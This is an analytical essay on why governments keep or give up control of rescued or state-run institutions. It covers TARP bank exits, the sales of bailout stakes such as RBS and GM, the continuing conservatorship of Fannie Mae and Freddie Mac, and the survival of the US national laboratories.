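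Nine of the 17 largest TARP recipients, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, repaid in June 2009. The Federal Reserve considered the other eight weaker. In November it offered to let them repay sooner if they raised at least $1 of new common equity for every $2 they repaid. According to *Exiting TARP* (2011), an audit by the program's special inspector general, regulators relaxed this rule within weeks, partly because banks wanted to escape the pay limits and the stigma of a bailout. Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo repaid in December, but only Citigroup met the one-for-two minimum.

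Statistical evidence on pay is less clear. *Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) found that banks with highly paid chief executives in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave TARP in 2009, but in an earlier version of the paper the link disappeared after controlling for other differences between banks. Large banks tend to pay more and also find it easier to raise capital, so the effects of pay and access to capital are hard to separate. *Assessing TARP* (Bayazitova and Shivdasani, 2012) also concluded that concerns about pay led banks to refuse the money or leave. Among 263 listed banks approved for TARP money, the 35 that turned it down tended to pay their chief executives more, according to research described by Boston College.

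Managers also tried to avoid directors chosen by the state. The Treasury could appoint up to two directors to a bank's board once the bank had missed six quarterly dividends. In *The Carrot and the Stick*, Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2021) counted how many banks in each quarter had missed a given number of payments. The count was 3.4 per cent lower at five missed payments than at four, but 24 per cent lower at six than at five. Banks that had missed five payments skipped about 0.42 payments on average in the next quarter, compared with 0.77 among banks that had missed six or more.

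The study also examines October 2012, when Citigroup's chairman, who had joined its board in a shake-up linked to the rescue, forced out the chief executive. Repayments then rose among banks where the Treasury could appoint directors, but not among the rest. This supports the idea that managers feared for their jobs, although the Treasury was also auctioning more of its remaining bank stakes that autumn, which may have encouraged weaker banks to settle.

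But a bank that wanted to leave still needed the money to repay. Wilson and Wu found that banks which raised private capital in 2009 were significantly more likely to repay early. Isyuk (2013), in *Determinants of the Allocation of Funds Under the Capital Purchase Program*, followed about 280 rescued banks and found that roughly half had repaid in full by July 2012. Larger banks tended to repay sooner, and those with many mortgages later. In 2011, 137 banks repaid with money from another Treasury scheme, the Small Business Lending Fund, so they still had Treasury funding.

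Wang, Jory and Ngo, in *The Cohabitation of Institutional Investors with The Government*, studied 202 listed banks and found that banks repaid the government faster when institutions such as pension funds owned more of their shares. Those institutions reduced their holdings around the time of repayment, so they may have chosen stronger banks rather than financed the repayment. The Congressional Oversight Panel warned in *Small Banks in the Capital Purchase Program* (2010) that small banks' limited access to capital markets would make repayment difficult.

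The terms also gave banks a reason to repay within five years, after which the dividend rose from 5 to 9 per cent. For banks that still could not repay, Massad, the Treasury official in charge of TARP, set out a plan to restructure some investments and sell others to private buyers. Pay limits seem to have sped up the exit of banks that could already afford to repay, while the rest had to wait for profits, new investors or an auction.

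### Waiting for the purchase price

Where a government held ordinary shares, the firm could not end state ownership by repaying the money. The government had to decide to sell, and the price it had paid strongly influenced that decision. The US Treasury started selling its Citigroup shares in April 2010, when they were trading above the $3.25 it needed to break even. It first sold AIG shares in May 2011 at $29, about 30 cents above its break-even price. Britain started selling its Lloyds shares in September 2013 at 75p each, having paid an average of 73.6p.

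The Treasury did not recover all its money from General Motors. It sold almost half its stake at $33 a share when the company returned to the stock market in November 2010, but then needed about $53 a share on the rest to break even. *US sells remaining GM stock* (2013), a Cars.com article, says the Treasury then held off because every sale meant recording a loss. In December 2012 it sold 200 million shares back to the company at $27.50 each and promised to sell the rest by March 2014. It finished three months early. MotorwayAmerica's *U.S. sells last shares of GM; no more 'Government Motors'* (2013) reports that executives and dealers had complained that the nickname "Government Motors" was hurting sales.

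The purchase price is a poor guide to when to sell. The money is spent whether or not the government keeps the shares, so a financial investor would ask only whether they are likely to earn more than the government's cost of borrowing. Ministers, however, also have to consider the press coverage when a sale turns a paper loss into a realized one. The December 2012 sale came six weeks after President Obama won re-election, and Britain first sold RBS shares at a loss three months after the Conservatives won the election of May 2015. Both sales fit the idea that governments prefer to take losses when the next election is furthest away, though two cases are weak evidence.

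### Why RBS took until 2025

Britain had paid an average of 502p a share for its stake in RBS, and in August 2015 it sold about 5 per cent of the bank at 330p. It did not sell again until June 2018, when it received 271p a share. The Covid pandemic then interrupted the sales, which resumed in March 2021 at less than 200p.

The price stayed low partly because nobody knew how much the bank's past business would still cost it. RBS lost money every year from 2008 to 2016 as it shrank its investment bank, compensated customers and settled lawsuits. The largest uncertainty was an investigation by the US Department of Justice into mortgage securities that RBS had sold before the crisis. In May 2018 the bank agreed to pay $4.9 billion, and the government sold its next block of shares within a month. General Motors, by contrast, emerged from bankruptcy without many of the old company's debts and legal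 claims.

RBS also could not pay ordinary dividends freely until 2016, when it finished buying out a special right to dividends that the government had acquired in the rescue. Lloyds was easier to sell because its business was mostly British retail banking and its share price had recovered by 2013.

From 2021 the government sold NatWest shares back to the bank in five blocks, while selling others on the market under a trading plan that raised £13.2 billion. Higher interest rates lifted bank profits, and the sales sped up as the share price rose, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Fully Divests Its NatWest Stake, 17 Years After Bailout* (2025). The government's stake fell from 38 per cent in December 2023 to zero in May 2025. In 2024 Labour ministers cancelled a planned sale to the public because the discount needed to attract small investors could have cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

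### Selling early or holding for value

George Osborne, the chancellor who began the RBS sales, argued in 2015 that the bank would do better in private hands and that an early sale could help the price of the remaining shares. Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, supported him. Opponents replied that taxpayers had paid for the recovery and should wait to share in it. In the United States, the dispute over the large banks was about safety. SIGTARP criticised the Treasury for encouraging the banks to repay quickly, before they had raised as much capital as they might have. Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, answered that pressing firms to raise private money early had left the economy in a better position. None of the large banks that left in 2009 has needed a government capital injection since, which supports Geithner's argument, although later rules also made banks hold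 more capital.

The American results support not selling immediately. In early 2010, the Congressional Budget Office's *The Troubled Asset Relief Program* put the expected cost of TARP's help at $36 billion for AIG and $34 billion for the car industry. The final costs were $15 billion and $12 billion. General Motors was not yet listed then, and AIG still depended on emergency loans, so any buyer would have demanded a very low price. A general stock market recovery also helped, but the government could not have counted on it.

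Once a firm was listed and stable, waiting to sell paid off less reliably. Ally's shares rose while the Treasury still held them, which reduced the cost of the car rescue. But the Treasury received $1.1 billion less for the General Motors shares it sold in December 2012 than it would have at the 2010 listing price.

The government's purchase price implies that it held about 9.1 billion RBS shares, worth roughly £29.9 billion at the August 2015 price of 330p. Over the next ten years, it received £24.8 billion from selling them and £4.9 billion in dividends, or £29.7 billion in all. The 2015 valuation overstates what an early sale would have raised, because selling most of a large bank at once would have lowered the price. Even so, holding out for better value over a decade brought in about the same cash as the 2015 price implied, before counting any interest on the government's debt.

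## Why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are still in conservatorship

The United States took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008 and still runs both. The two companies have made a profit every year since 2012, so the government is not waiting for them to recover.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders rather than lending to homebuyers themselves. Lenders can use the money to make new loans. The companies bundle the mortgages into bonds and charge a guarantee fee for promising to pay the bondholders if borrowers default. KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026) puts their share of American home loans at roughly 70 per cent. Before 2008 they had private shareholders but charters from Congress, and investors assumed that the government would never let them fail. That assumption let them borrow cheaply while holding little capital against losses.

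### The terms of the rescue

The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of July 2008 created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), and allowed the Treasury to invest in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On 6 September the FHFA put both into conservatorship, a legal status in which a regulator runs a troubled company without owning or liquidating it. The agency took over the powers of the directors, managers and shareholders. The next day the Treasury agreed to cover the shortfall if either company's liabilities exceeded its assets, at first up to $100 billion each.

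Henry Paulson, then treasury secretary, described the conservatorship as a time-out while politicians decided the companies' future. He gave no end date, and it has now lasted eighteen years. The U.S. Treasury's *Notes to the FY 2025 Financial Statements* still say that the government does not expect its relationship with the companies to be permanent.

In return for its promise, the Treasury received senior preferred stock, which each company must pay before its other shares. The stock's liquidation preference, the sum its holder must receive before other shareholders get anything, started at $1 billion per company and rose with every dollar the company drew. The Treasury also received warrants, which expire on 7 September 2028, to buy 79.9 per cent of each company's common stock for almost nothing.

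The Treasury's preferred stock in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac originally paid a dividend of 10 per cent a year. Suppose the Treasury held a liquidation preference of $100 in a company that had no capital of its own and earned $4 that year. The company owed a $10 dividend, so it had to draw the other $6 from the Treasury. The draw raised the preference to $106 and the next year's dividend to $10.60. By 2012 the two companies owed about $19 billion a year in dividends, more than they could reliably earn.

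In August 2012 the Treasury and the FHFA replaced the fixed dividend with a profit sweep, which required each company to hand over its whole net worth above a small reserve that was due to shrink to zero. The companies no longer had to borrow from the Treasury to pay its dividends, but they were already returning to profit. In 2013 they paid about $130 billion, partly because they had restored the value of deferred tax assets on their books. These payments did not reduce the liquidation preference, and the companies could not build up capital.

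A 2019 amendment let Fannie Mae keep $25 billion and Freddie Mac $20 billion. Another, in January 2021, let them keep all their earnings until they met the FHFA's capital rules. Both amendments raised the Treasury's liquidation preference by the amount the companies retained. In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Treasury and the FHFA added a review process before any release from conservatorship and restored the Treasury's right to refuse one.

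### Why profits do not buy freedom

According to the Treasury, its combined preference rose from $333.5 billion to $360.3 billion in the year to September 2025, although it paid the companies nothing that year. The whole increase came from their retained earnings. These are added to the preference after a one-quarter delay, so its later values can be estimated from the companies' results.

| Both companies together | 30 September 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
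|---|---|---|
| Net worth | $173bn | $194bn |
| Treasury's liquidation preference | $360bn | About $380bn |
| Shortfall | $187bn | About $186bn |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac added $21 billion to their net worth in nine months, yet the shortfall barely changed. The net worth figures come from the quarterly results of Fannie Mae (2025, 2026) and Freddie Mac (2025, 2026). Freddie Mac (2026) also reports that its preference was $146.6 billion in June 2026, and the rule implies about $234 billion for Fannie Mae. By the same rule, the combined preference reached about $388 billion at the end of September 2026. An analyst quoted in National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae g-fee gains outweighed by loss provisions, valuations* expects Fannie Mae to report zero earnings per share every quarter, because an amount equal to all its net income is added to the Treasury's claim.

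Capital requirements are a separate obstacle. The FHFA's rules don't count the senior preferred stock as capital, so Fannie Mae had a capital deficit of $25.4 billion in September 2025 despite a net worth of $105.5 billion, as National Mortgage News reported. To meet the full requirement, it had to eliminate that deficit and build another $190 billion in capital. Retained profits do count toward the requirement, and Fannie Mae's net worth grew by about $14 billion over the following year, to $119.6 billion in September 2026 (Once, 2026, *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year*). At that pace, it would need about fifteen years to close the gap. Its capital was still $30 billion below zero on a narrower measure that also excludes its older preferred shares.

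New investors could supply the capital faster, but few would buy common shares that rank behind the Treasury's $380 billion claim. Unlike rescued banks, which could free themselves by repaying the Treasury, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have no general right to repay it, and the profits they paid the Treasury before 2019 did not reduce its claim.

The government can remove this obstacle whenever it likes, in at least three ways, because a new agreement needs only the consent of the Treasury and the FHFA. Suppose the two companies together are worth $300 billion (an invented figure) and the preference is $380 billion. In a receivership, the FHFA would move the business into new companies and pay claims on the old ones in order of rank, so the Treasury would take the whole $300 billion. In a conversion, the Treasury would swap its preferred stock for common stock, as it did at AIG in 2011, and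 could leave existing shareholders with a very small stake. If the Treasury cancelled the preference and used its warrants, it would own 79.9 per cent, or about $240 billion, and private shareholders would have the other $60 billion, ignoring the older preferred shares.

The choice between these routes therefore mostly determines who gets the money. The Treasury valued its warrants at $7.9 billion in September 2024 and $78.6 billion a year later, because the price of the common shares had soared. Those shares would be worth little if the Treasury insisted on its full preference, so the people buying them were betting that it would not.

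Estimates of what a sale would raise are rough. Commercial Observer's *Multifamily Financing Market in Limbo Amid Fannie, Freddie Privatization Unknowns* (2026) cites one of $382 billion from a strategist at the bank Santander and another of more than $300 billion from Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager who owns shares in both companies. Ackman has proposed treating the preferred stock as already repaid, which would make his shares far more valuable.

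### What holds control in place

Income to the Treasury explains why control lasted through the 2010s better than it explains why control continues today. The companies drew a total of about $191 billion and have paid about $301 billion in dividends, roughly $246 billion of that from 2013 on. While the sweep of their profits lasted, it reduced the deficit without anyone having to vote for a tax, and releasing the companies would have ended those payments. But the payments stopped after 2019, and control continued. The Treasury now has a growing claim on paper, which works rather like the price it paid for its General Motors shares. An official who cancelled the claim would have to explain why the government had given up $380 billion, even if no buyer would ever have paid that much for it.

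Congress also raises money from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In December 2011 it paid for a two-month payroll tax cut by adding a tenth of a percentage point to the companies' guarantee fees, about $300 a year on a $300,000 loan. The levy was due to expire in 2021, but that year's infrastructure law extended it to September 2032. It raised $6.4 billion in fiscal year 2025. This revenue gives Congress a reason to oppose reforms that would shrink or replace the companies. The levy does not directly stop the FHFA from releasing them, since it would still apply after release.

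Politicians of both parties also fear being blamed for higher mortgage rates. Bond investors accept low returns partly because the Treasury stands behind the companies' guarantees, with up to $254.1 billion still available. If release weakened that support, investors would probably want higher returns, and lenders would pass the cost on to borrowers. An extra quarter of a point on a new 30-year loan of $400,000 at 7.5 per cent would add about $69 to the monthly payment, though nobody knows whether the increase would be that large. The Treasury's commitment has no expiry date, so officials could leave it in place after release, but investors might doubt that a later government would honour it as generously.

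Shareholder lawsuits have changed less than either side expected. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FHFA had acted within its powers when it agreed to the profit sweep. The same ruling let the president dismiss the agency's director at will, and President Biden replaced the director that day. This gave the White House more power over the companies, although the shareholders had sued to loosen the government's hold. In a separate case in August 2023, a jury in Washington awarded shareholders about $612 million. That is about 0.2 per cent of the dividends the Treasury has collected, too little to make keeping control expensive.

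The litigation may matter more through its effect on future investors, who would want to know that the government could not rewrite the terms again. The 2021 amendment also made the end of the main lawsuits a condition of release.

Congress has failed to agree on a replacement. A Senate bill to wind down both companies and create a public insurer for mortgage bonds passed the banking committee by 13 votes to 9 in 2014, but never reached a vote of the full Senate. Many Republicans wanted a smaller federal role, while Democrats on the left of the party thought the bill did too little for poorer borrowers. Deadlock between the parties can't be the whole explanation, because each party has held the White House and both houses of Congress twice since the takeover without ending the conservatorships. The companies could also be released without a new law, although an explicit, permanent federal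 guarantee would require one.

### The uses of a company the government runs

Bill Pulte, whom President Trump appointed to lead the FHFA in March 2025, dismissed many of the companies' directors and made himself chairman of both boards. KIOS notes that federal law bars the FHFA's director from holding a position at either company. The agency says he had the authority, but the economist Simon Johnson, one of the dismissed directors, considers the move legally dubious.

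In January 2026 Trump ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy mortgage bonds to make housing more affordable. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted them to buy bonds roughly as fast as the Federal Reserve was reducing its own holdings, about $15 billion a month (Reuters, *Bessent*). The government was thus using the two companies to offset the Federal Reserve's policy without asking Congress for money.

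The companies' purchases fell well short of the $200 billion that Trump's announcement had implied. McBride (2026), in *Lawler*, published figures from the housing economist Tom Lawler showing that their holdings had grown by $57.6 billion by the end of October, less than $6 billion a month. The gap between the yields on mortgage bonds and government bonds narrowed sharply the day after the announcement but later widened again. Lawler also found both companies unusually exposed to a rise in interest rates.

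The benefit to borrowers was therefore small at best, but the episode helps explain why control lasts. A president who released the companies would lose the ability to announce action on housing costs within a day and leave any losses on their books.

### The share sale of 2025 and 2026

Trump tried and failed to end government control of the companies in his first term. In August 2025 he discussed a share offering with the heads of several large banks. The plan was to raise about $30 billion by selling 5 to 15 per cent of the companies' stock, valuing them together at $500 billion or more, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says US Still Weighing Share Sale for Fannie, Freddie* (2026). Even a successful sale would have left the state with most of the stock, and the FHFA could have kept both companies in conservatorship.

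In December 2025, a Bloomberg analysis cited by Commercial Observer already estimated about a one-in-three chance that the government would not finish privatizing the companies before Trump's term ends in January 2029. In June 2026, Trump also made Pulte acting director of national intelligence. *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie* (Delouya, 2026) quotes Susan Wachter, a professor of real estate at the University of Pennsylvania, who thought the effort had stalled and called a sale a round-the-clock job. Trump said that week that he had not dropped the idea, but that it was "not a rush". By then, the companies' shares had fallen more than 30 per cent since January.

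On 20 October Bessent put the question off again, telling reporters that "the next year, the year after, we will be tackling the ownership structure" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). Two days later Ackman appealed for an end to the conservatorship by the end of 2027. By mid-November *How the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Privatization Fell Apart* (Pascus, 2026) treated the privatization attempt as over and linked its failure to both Trump and Pulte.

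Pulte's second job probably slowed the work, but the president would be unlikely to have given it to him if the sale had been urgent. Interest rates better explain the delay. They rose during 2026, and Fannie Mae's economists expect the 30-year mortgage rate to average 7.5 per cent in 2027. A sale that seemed to push rates even higher would be hard to defend, while postponing it did the administration little harm outside the stock market.

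The Treasury's warrants expire in September 2028, which falls within Bessent's vague timetable and might force a decision. But the deadline is weak, because the Treasury can exercise the warrants at almost no cost and keep the shares, or agree with the FHFA to extend them.

### Whether to let them go

Supporters of release point out that the companies are profitable and the Treasury has received $110 billion more than it paid in. The second quarter of 2026 was Fannie Mae's 34th profitable quarter in a row, and its net worth had grown by $103 billion since the start of 2020. Opponents answer that those profits depend on public support. The companies currently pay no fee for the Treasury's commitment, and private investors would expect them to hold far more capital before lending on similar terms. The figures show that the companies can survive an ordinary year, but are weaker evidence of how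 they would fare in another housing crash without state support.

A sale would also bring cash to a government with large debts, but the cash would mostly replace future income because the Treasury already has first claim on the companies' value. Private owners might take over risk that taxpayers now carry, but not if investors still expected the government to rescue the companies. In that case, the companies could return to their position before 2008, when shareholders kept the gains and the public was exposed to the losses.

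Ackman made a more political argument, warning that a future Democratic administration could use the companies for its own ends (McAlinden, 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). He has a financial interest in their release, but the bond purchases of 2026 suggest that the concern is reasonable whichever party holds office. Restricting what the FHFA may order the companies to do would address this concern without a sale, but an administration or Congress would have to be willing to limit its own side's power.

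Supporters of the conservatorship say it works, since mortgages remained available through the pandemic and the later rise in interest rates. They also warn that a mistake in returning the companies to private control could disrupt a market most homebuyers depend on. Critics reply that taxpayers already bear the risk of a crash. The Treasury considers further draws on its funds unlikely but possible, and the companies still have far less capital than their regulator says they need.

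That shortfall justifies delaying a full release, since investors would be asked to trust companies that do not yet meet their regulator's standard, but it does not justify letting the liquidation preference keep growing. The Treasury could fix its claim at today's level while the companies build capital under FHFA supervision. Every dollar they earned would then narrow the gap between their net worth and that claim.

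## How the US national laboratories outlived their first missions

The US national laboratories have stayed under state control through several changes of mission, whereas Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still do the job they did before the government took control of them. Some of the laboratories began as secret sites for making an atomic bomb. The Department of Energy now owns seventeen laboratories, whose staff work on batteries and climate models as well as nuclear weapons.

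### From wartime sites to permanent laboratories

During the Second World War, the US army built several sites for the Manhattan Project, the programme to develop the atomic bomb, and hired universities and companies to run them. The University of California managed Los Alamos in New Mexico, where physicists designed the weapon. The University of Chicago managed Clinton Laboratories in Tennessee, where a pilot reactor produced the first gram-sized samples of plutonium. Many of the scientists went back to their universities soon after Japan surrendered, and those who stayed did not know whether the sites would stay open.

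The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the sites in January 1947, and required it to support research as well as build weapons. The Act also let the commission work through contractors. The duty to support research probably did as much to make the sites permanent as the lack of an expiry date, because research, unlike an order for bombs, has no natural end.

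The laboratories then outlasted the commission, which Congress abolished in 1974. Its research went to a new energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. State control of the sites has lasted almost eighty years, but nobody had promised to give them up, so there is no promised duration to compare with that figure.

### Who owns, employs, pays and chooses

In the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) form, the state owns the land, buildings and equipment. A university, company or non-profit organisation runs the site under contract and employs the staff, who are not civil servants. When the Department of Energy changes contractor, most of the staff stay and get a new employer. *Uncertain Progress in Implementing National Laboratory Reforms* (1998), by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 23 laboratories, 19 of them run by contractors. By 2015 the department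 had 17, and contractors ran all but one, according to *Interim Report* (Cohon, Glauthier and colleagues, 2015), the first findings of a congressional commission.

Most of the money comes from Congress through the department. In the late 1990s, the nine largest laboratories received more than $6 billion a year, about $1 billion of it from other customers, mainly federal agencies, according to *Fixing the National Laboratory System* (Charles Curtis, John McTague and David Cheney, Issues in Science and Technology, 1997).

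The Department of Energy and its laboratories both help choose the laboratories' work. Researchers propose projects, and separate offices in the department decide which to fund. GAO's *Clearer Missions and Better Management are Needed at the National Laboratories* (1997) found that the department managed "program by program", without treating each laboratory as a whole. Laboratory directors also have small funds for research they choose, but the department had to review all 1,662 projects supported by these funds in fiscal year 2014.

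A contractor earns a fee and some prestige from running a laboratory, but it has no capital invested in the site and cannot sell it. It therefore has good reason to want the laboratory to continue and little reason to ask for ownership. Officials can also respond to failure by replacing the contractor, without changing who owns the laboratory. The Department of Energy did this at Los Alamos in 2006, after repeated security and management problems.

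### New work for Oak Ridge and Livermore

The table compares the original work of the nine largest laboratories with the main missions and planned budgets that Issues in Science and Technology listed for fiscal year 1998.

| Laboratory | Original work | Main mission, 1998 | Budget, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | Weapons engineering | National security | $1,307m |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | National security | $1,146m |
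| Livermore | Bomb design | National security | $1,080m |
| Idaho | Reactor testing | Environment | $715m |
| Oak Ridge | Pilot plutonium production | Energy and science | $605m |
| Argonne | Reactor design | Science | $579m |
| Pacific Northwest | Research for a plutonium plant | Environment | $494m |
| Brookhaven | Reactors and accelerators for universities | Science | $480m |
| Berkeley | Accelerators | Science | $268m |

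Clinton Laboratories, which became Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1948, lost its main purpose at the end of 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission decided to concentrate reactor development at Argonne, near Chicago. Oak Ridge continued its work on radioactive isotopes, chemistry and biology, and soon regained reactor work through a project to build a nuclear-powered bomber. After President Kennedy cancelled the bomber in 1961, the laboratory's director, Alvin Weinberg, found it work on removing salt from seawater and on civil defence. The oil crisis of 1973 brought money for research on saving energy. In 2022 Oak Ridge's Frontier became the first computer on the public rankings to pass a billion billion calculations a second. *Radical by Design*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits Weinberg with the term "Big Science" and notes that he had mixed feelings about it.

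The historian Peter Westwick explains such changes through competition between laboratories. His book *The National Labs* (2003) follows six of them from 1947 to 1974, and a review by Hoddeson (2004) identifies its central theme as what Westwick calls "systemicity". Because the laboratories belonged to one system, each had to offer the commission something that the others did not. On this account, the laboratories did much to create their own new missions, as competition pushed them from weapons and reactors into other physical science and biomedical research.

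Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos in weapons design. Over the next forty years the share of its work devoted to national security fell from 90 to about 40 per cent, according to *The Governance and Organization Issue*, a chapter of a 1995 task force report. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, which removed the usual way of checking a design. The Department of Energy replaced tests with "stockpile stewardship", in which staff take apart a sample of ageing warheads, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and compare the results with computer simulations based on old test data.

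Stewardship was needed because the existing warheads were aging. But it also required expensive new equipment, including the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that compresses fuel until it fuses. The department finished building the laser at Livermore in 2009, which gave the laboratory another reason to stay open.

### The people who defend the laboratories

Many people have a stake in the laboratories. In 1998 the laboratories employed about 60,000 people in 14 states and cost more than $10 billion a year, according to GAO. Los Alamos is the largest employer in northern New Mexico, so local businesses depend on it too.

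Members of Congress from these places seek positions from which they can protect the laboratories. In 1995 Steve Schiff of New Mexico, which has two of the largest, chaired a House subcommittee considering four bills to reform or shrink the laboratories, the American Institute of Physics reported. Two decades later, a Democratic senator from Illinois and a Republican senator from Idaho founded a National Laboratory Caucus. They wanted to rally support before the 2015 commission made its recommendations, according to POGO's *Energy Labs Feel Heat as Their Effectiveness Is Examined*.

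The Department of Energy also depends on the laboratories it supervises, because they do much of its work. When Republicans in Congress threatened to abolish the department in 1995, it tried to save itself by offering to shrink and restructure the laboratories (Sternberg, in *National Labs Resist GOP Assault*). To protect itself, a supervising agency may therefore cut back organizations it depends on.

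### Why closure saves little at first

The second mechanism is sunk capability, meaning equipment and skills that would be costly to rebuild but are worth little to a private buyer. A research reactor is an extreme example, because it is expensive to replace, few companies could use it, and its owner must eventually dismantle it. Companies do want supercomputers, but these go out of date within several years. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) reports that the department's machines can together perform more than four thousand billion billion low-precision calculations a second. These machines give the laboratories a strong position in research today, but keeping that position requires new spending every few years.

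Contamination also reduces what the government would save by selling or closing a laboratory. In 2013 the Department of Energy was spending about $6 billion a year on environmental clean-up, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The government would have to pay for past pollution even if a laboratory closed, and closing it may mean paying some of the cost sooner. A private buyer would probably insist that the government keep the liability.

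Some of the laboratories' capability is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. Michael Lubell, a physicist who spoke for the American Physical Society, warned in 2013 that most experienced scientists would leave rather than move to another site. His society had an interest in the argument because it represents such scientists, but a government cannot order civilian researchers to transfer as it can soldiers.

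Suppose a laboratory costs $500 million a year to run (all figures here are invented). If the government closes it, other laboratories must take over essential work at $350 million a year, and moving equipment and making the site safe costs a one-time $600 million. Closure then saves $150 million a year, so the savings take four years to cover the upfront cost. An energy secretary who expects to leave office in two years would face the protests and leave before that happened.

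Yet the department did close weapons factories after the Cold War, including Rocky Flats, a contractor-run plant in Colorado that made plutonium cores for bombs and had employed thousands of people. Its workers had representatives in Congress, and its equipment would have been costly to replace. But the plant was badly contaminated, and the military no longer needed what it made. Supporters of the laboratories had a stronger case because the scientists could plausibly use their skills in another programme, while a factory with one main product could not easily find a new use.

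### The Galvin task force

In 1994 the department asked Robert Galvin, a former chairman of Motorola, to lead a task force on the future of ten laboratories. Its report, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), concluded that the system was too big for its work. It attributed the excess to poor management, surplus capacity for designing weapons and political resistance to cuts. It also criticised the laboratories for searching for "new missions" to preserve their size.

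The task force named no laboratory for closure. It came closest when it proposed that Livermore transfer most of its direct work on the stockpile to the other weapons laboratories over about five years.

The Galvin task force mainly criticized the GOCO form itself. It argued that officials and Congress had added so many rules and audits that the government was in effect operating the laboratories. It proposed a non-profit corporation under trustees appointed by the president. The corporation would divide federal money among its laboratories, and the government would buy research from it much as a company buys from a supplier. Members disagreed about whether to include the weapons laboratories. They expected the change to make laboratories 20 to 50 per cent more effective, but they relied heavily on estimates that laboratory staff called out in meetings and on experience in private industry.

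The Department of Energy agreed that the system was broken but doubted that a corporation would be practical soon or last long, according to AIP's *DOE Responds to Galvin Report Recommendations* (1995). It instead created an advisory Laboratory Operations Board of 13 senior officials and 9 outside members. Three years later GAO counted nearly 30 reports on the laboratories' missions and management, most of them since the early 1980s. GAO found that the department had reduced paperwork but could not demonstrate fundamental change. The board's co-chairman, McTague, thought this understated the progress and gave the department a B for its reforms, up from a C-minus two years before (AIP).

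President Clinton decided Livermore's future in September 1995, when he declared all three weapons laboratories essential. A month earlier he had announced that he would seek a complete ban on nuclear tests, citing assurances from the laboratories' directors that stewardship could replace testing. Few people outside the laboratories could judge whether that was true. The directors' expertise gave them something close to a veto over the ban, and Clinton might have lost their support if he had cut back one of their laboratories.

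AIP's *House Defeats Plans to Cut National Laboratories* (1995) reports that in October the House of Representatives rejected a one-third cut in staff at the non-defence laboratories by 286 votes to 135. Bill Richardson, whose New Mexico district included Los Alamos, had offered a 15 per cent cut as a substitute, which lost by 247 to 147. A proposal to sell most of the laboratories failed on a voice vote. Local jobs alone cannot explain these results, because far fewer than 247 members had a laboratory in or near their district. Some may have traded votes with colleagues, but others probably agreed with the chairman of the Science Committee that the laboratories were national assets.

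### Useful or entrenched

The simplest objection to the constituency explanation is that governments kept the laboratories because they were useful. Cohon and colleagues supported this view, finding that most duplication between laboratories was deliberate and that competition between the weapons laboratories had sometimes cut costs. Other federal agencies were very satisfied with the quality of the work, though many thought it expensive. Many scientific facilities had more applicants than they could serve, but academic users who publish their results generally pay nothing, so this shows only that demand is high when use is free. Use by agencies that pay and could go elsewhere is better evidence of usefulness.

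The department's research budget had also stayed fairly constant for forty years, while its share of federal research spending fell from a peak of 18 per cent to less than 9. Even if the constituency was strong enough to keep laboratories open, it could not make their funding keep pace with other federal research.

Military bases are a fair comparison because they also bring jobs to particular districts. Starting in 1988, Congress let independent commissions choose bases to close, and their recommendations took effect unless Congress voted to overturn them. Congress let the 1991 and 1993 rounds proceed because each affected only a minority of members, according to Washington Technology's *Base-Closing Panel for Energy Department?* (1995). The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* reports that four commissions recommended closing 98 major bases and that the Defense Department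 at one point expected to save about $57 billion over twenty years. Ordinary politics had evidently protected bases that the military could do without.

The laboratories have never faced this test. House of Representatives' *H.R. 87* (1995) would have created a laboratory commission, but it was not the last attempt. A later bill saw no major action after the month it was introduced (ProPublica's *National Energy Laboratories Reorganization Commission Act of 1997*). The department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, proposed an independent panel in 2011, when support costs made up 35 to 40 per cent of laboratory operating costs (Research Professional News' *DOE considers whether labs need consolidation* (2011)). Two years later he told Congress that some members had called the idea dead on arrival. Their resistance suggests they feared a commission might close laboratories, though it doesn't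 prove any particular laboratory was unnecessary.

If a laboratory's funding falls when its senator leaves the appropriations committee, even though outside reviewers rate its research as highly as before, politics was probably sustaining the laboratory. Pete Domenici of New Mexico, for years the laboratories' most powerful defender in the Senate, retired in 2009. Los Alamos's budget has since grown to more than $4 billion a year, mainly because the government wants new plutonium cores. One case is weak evidence, and New Mexico has had other influential senators, but the growth suggests that military demand sustains Los Alamos.

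The evidence of usefulness is therefore strongest for the weapons laboratories. The case for having so many other laboratories, and such large ones, remains largely untested. Advisers to the Department of Energy (2016) called the commission's final report "a thorough recitation of a well-told story" and noted that Congress and the department had not followed earlier advice on simplifying management.

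### The Genesis Mission

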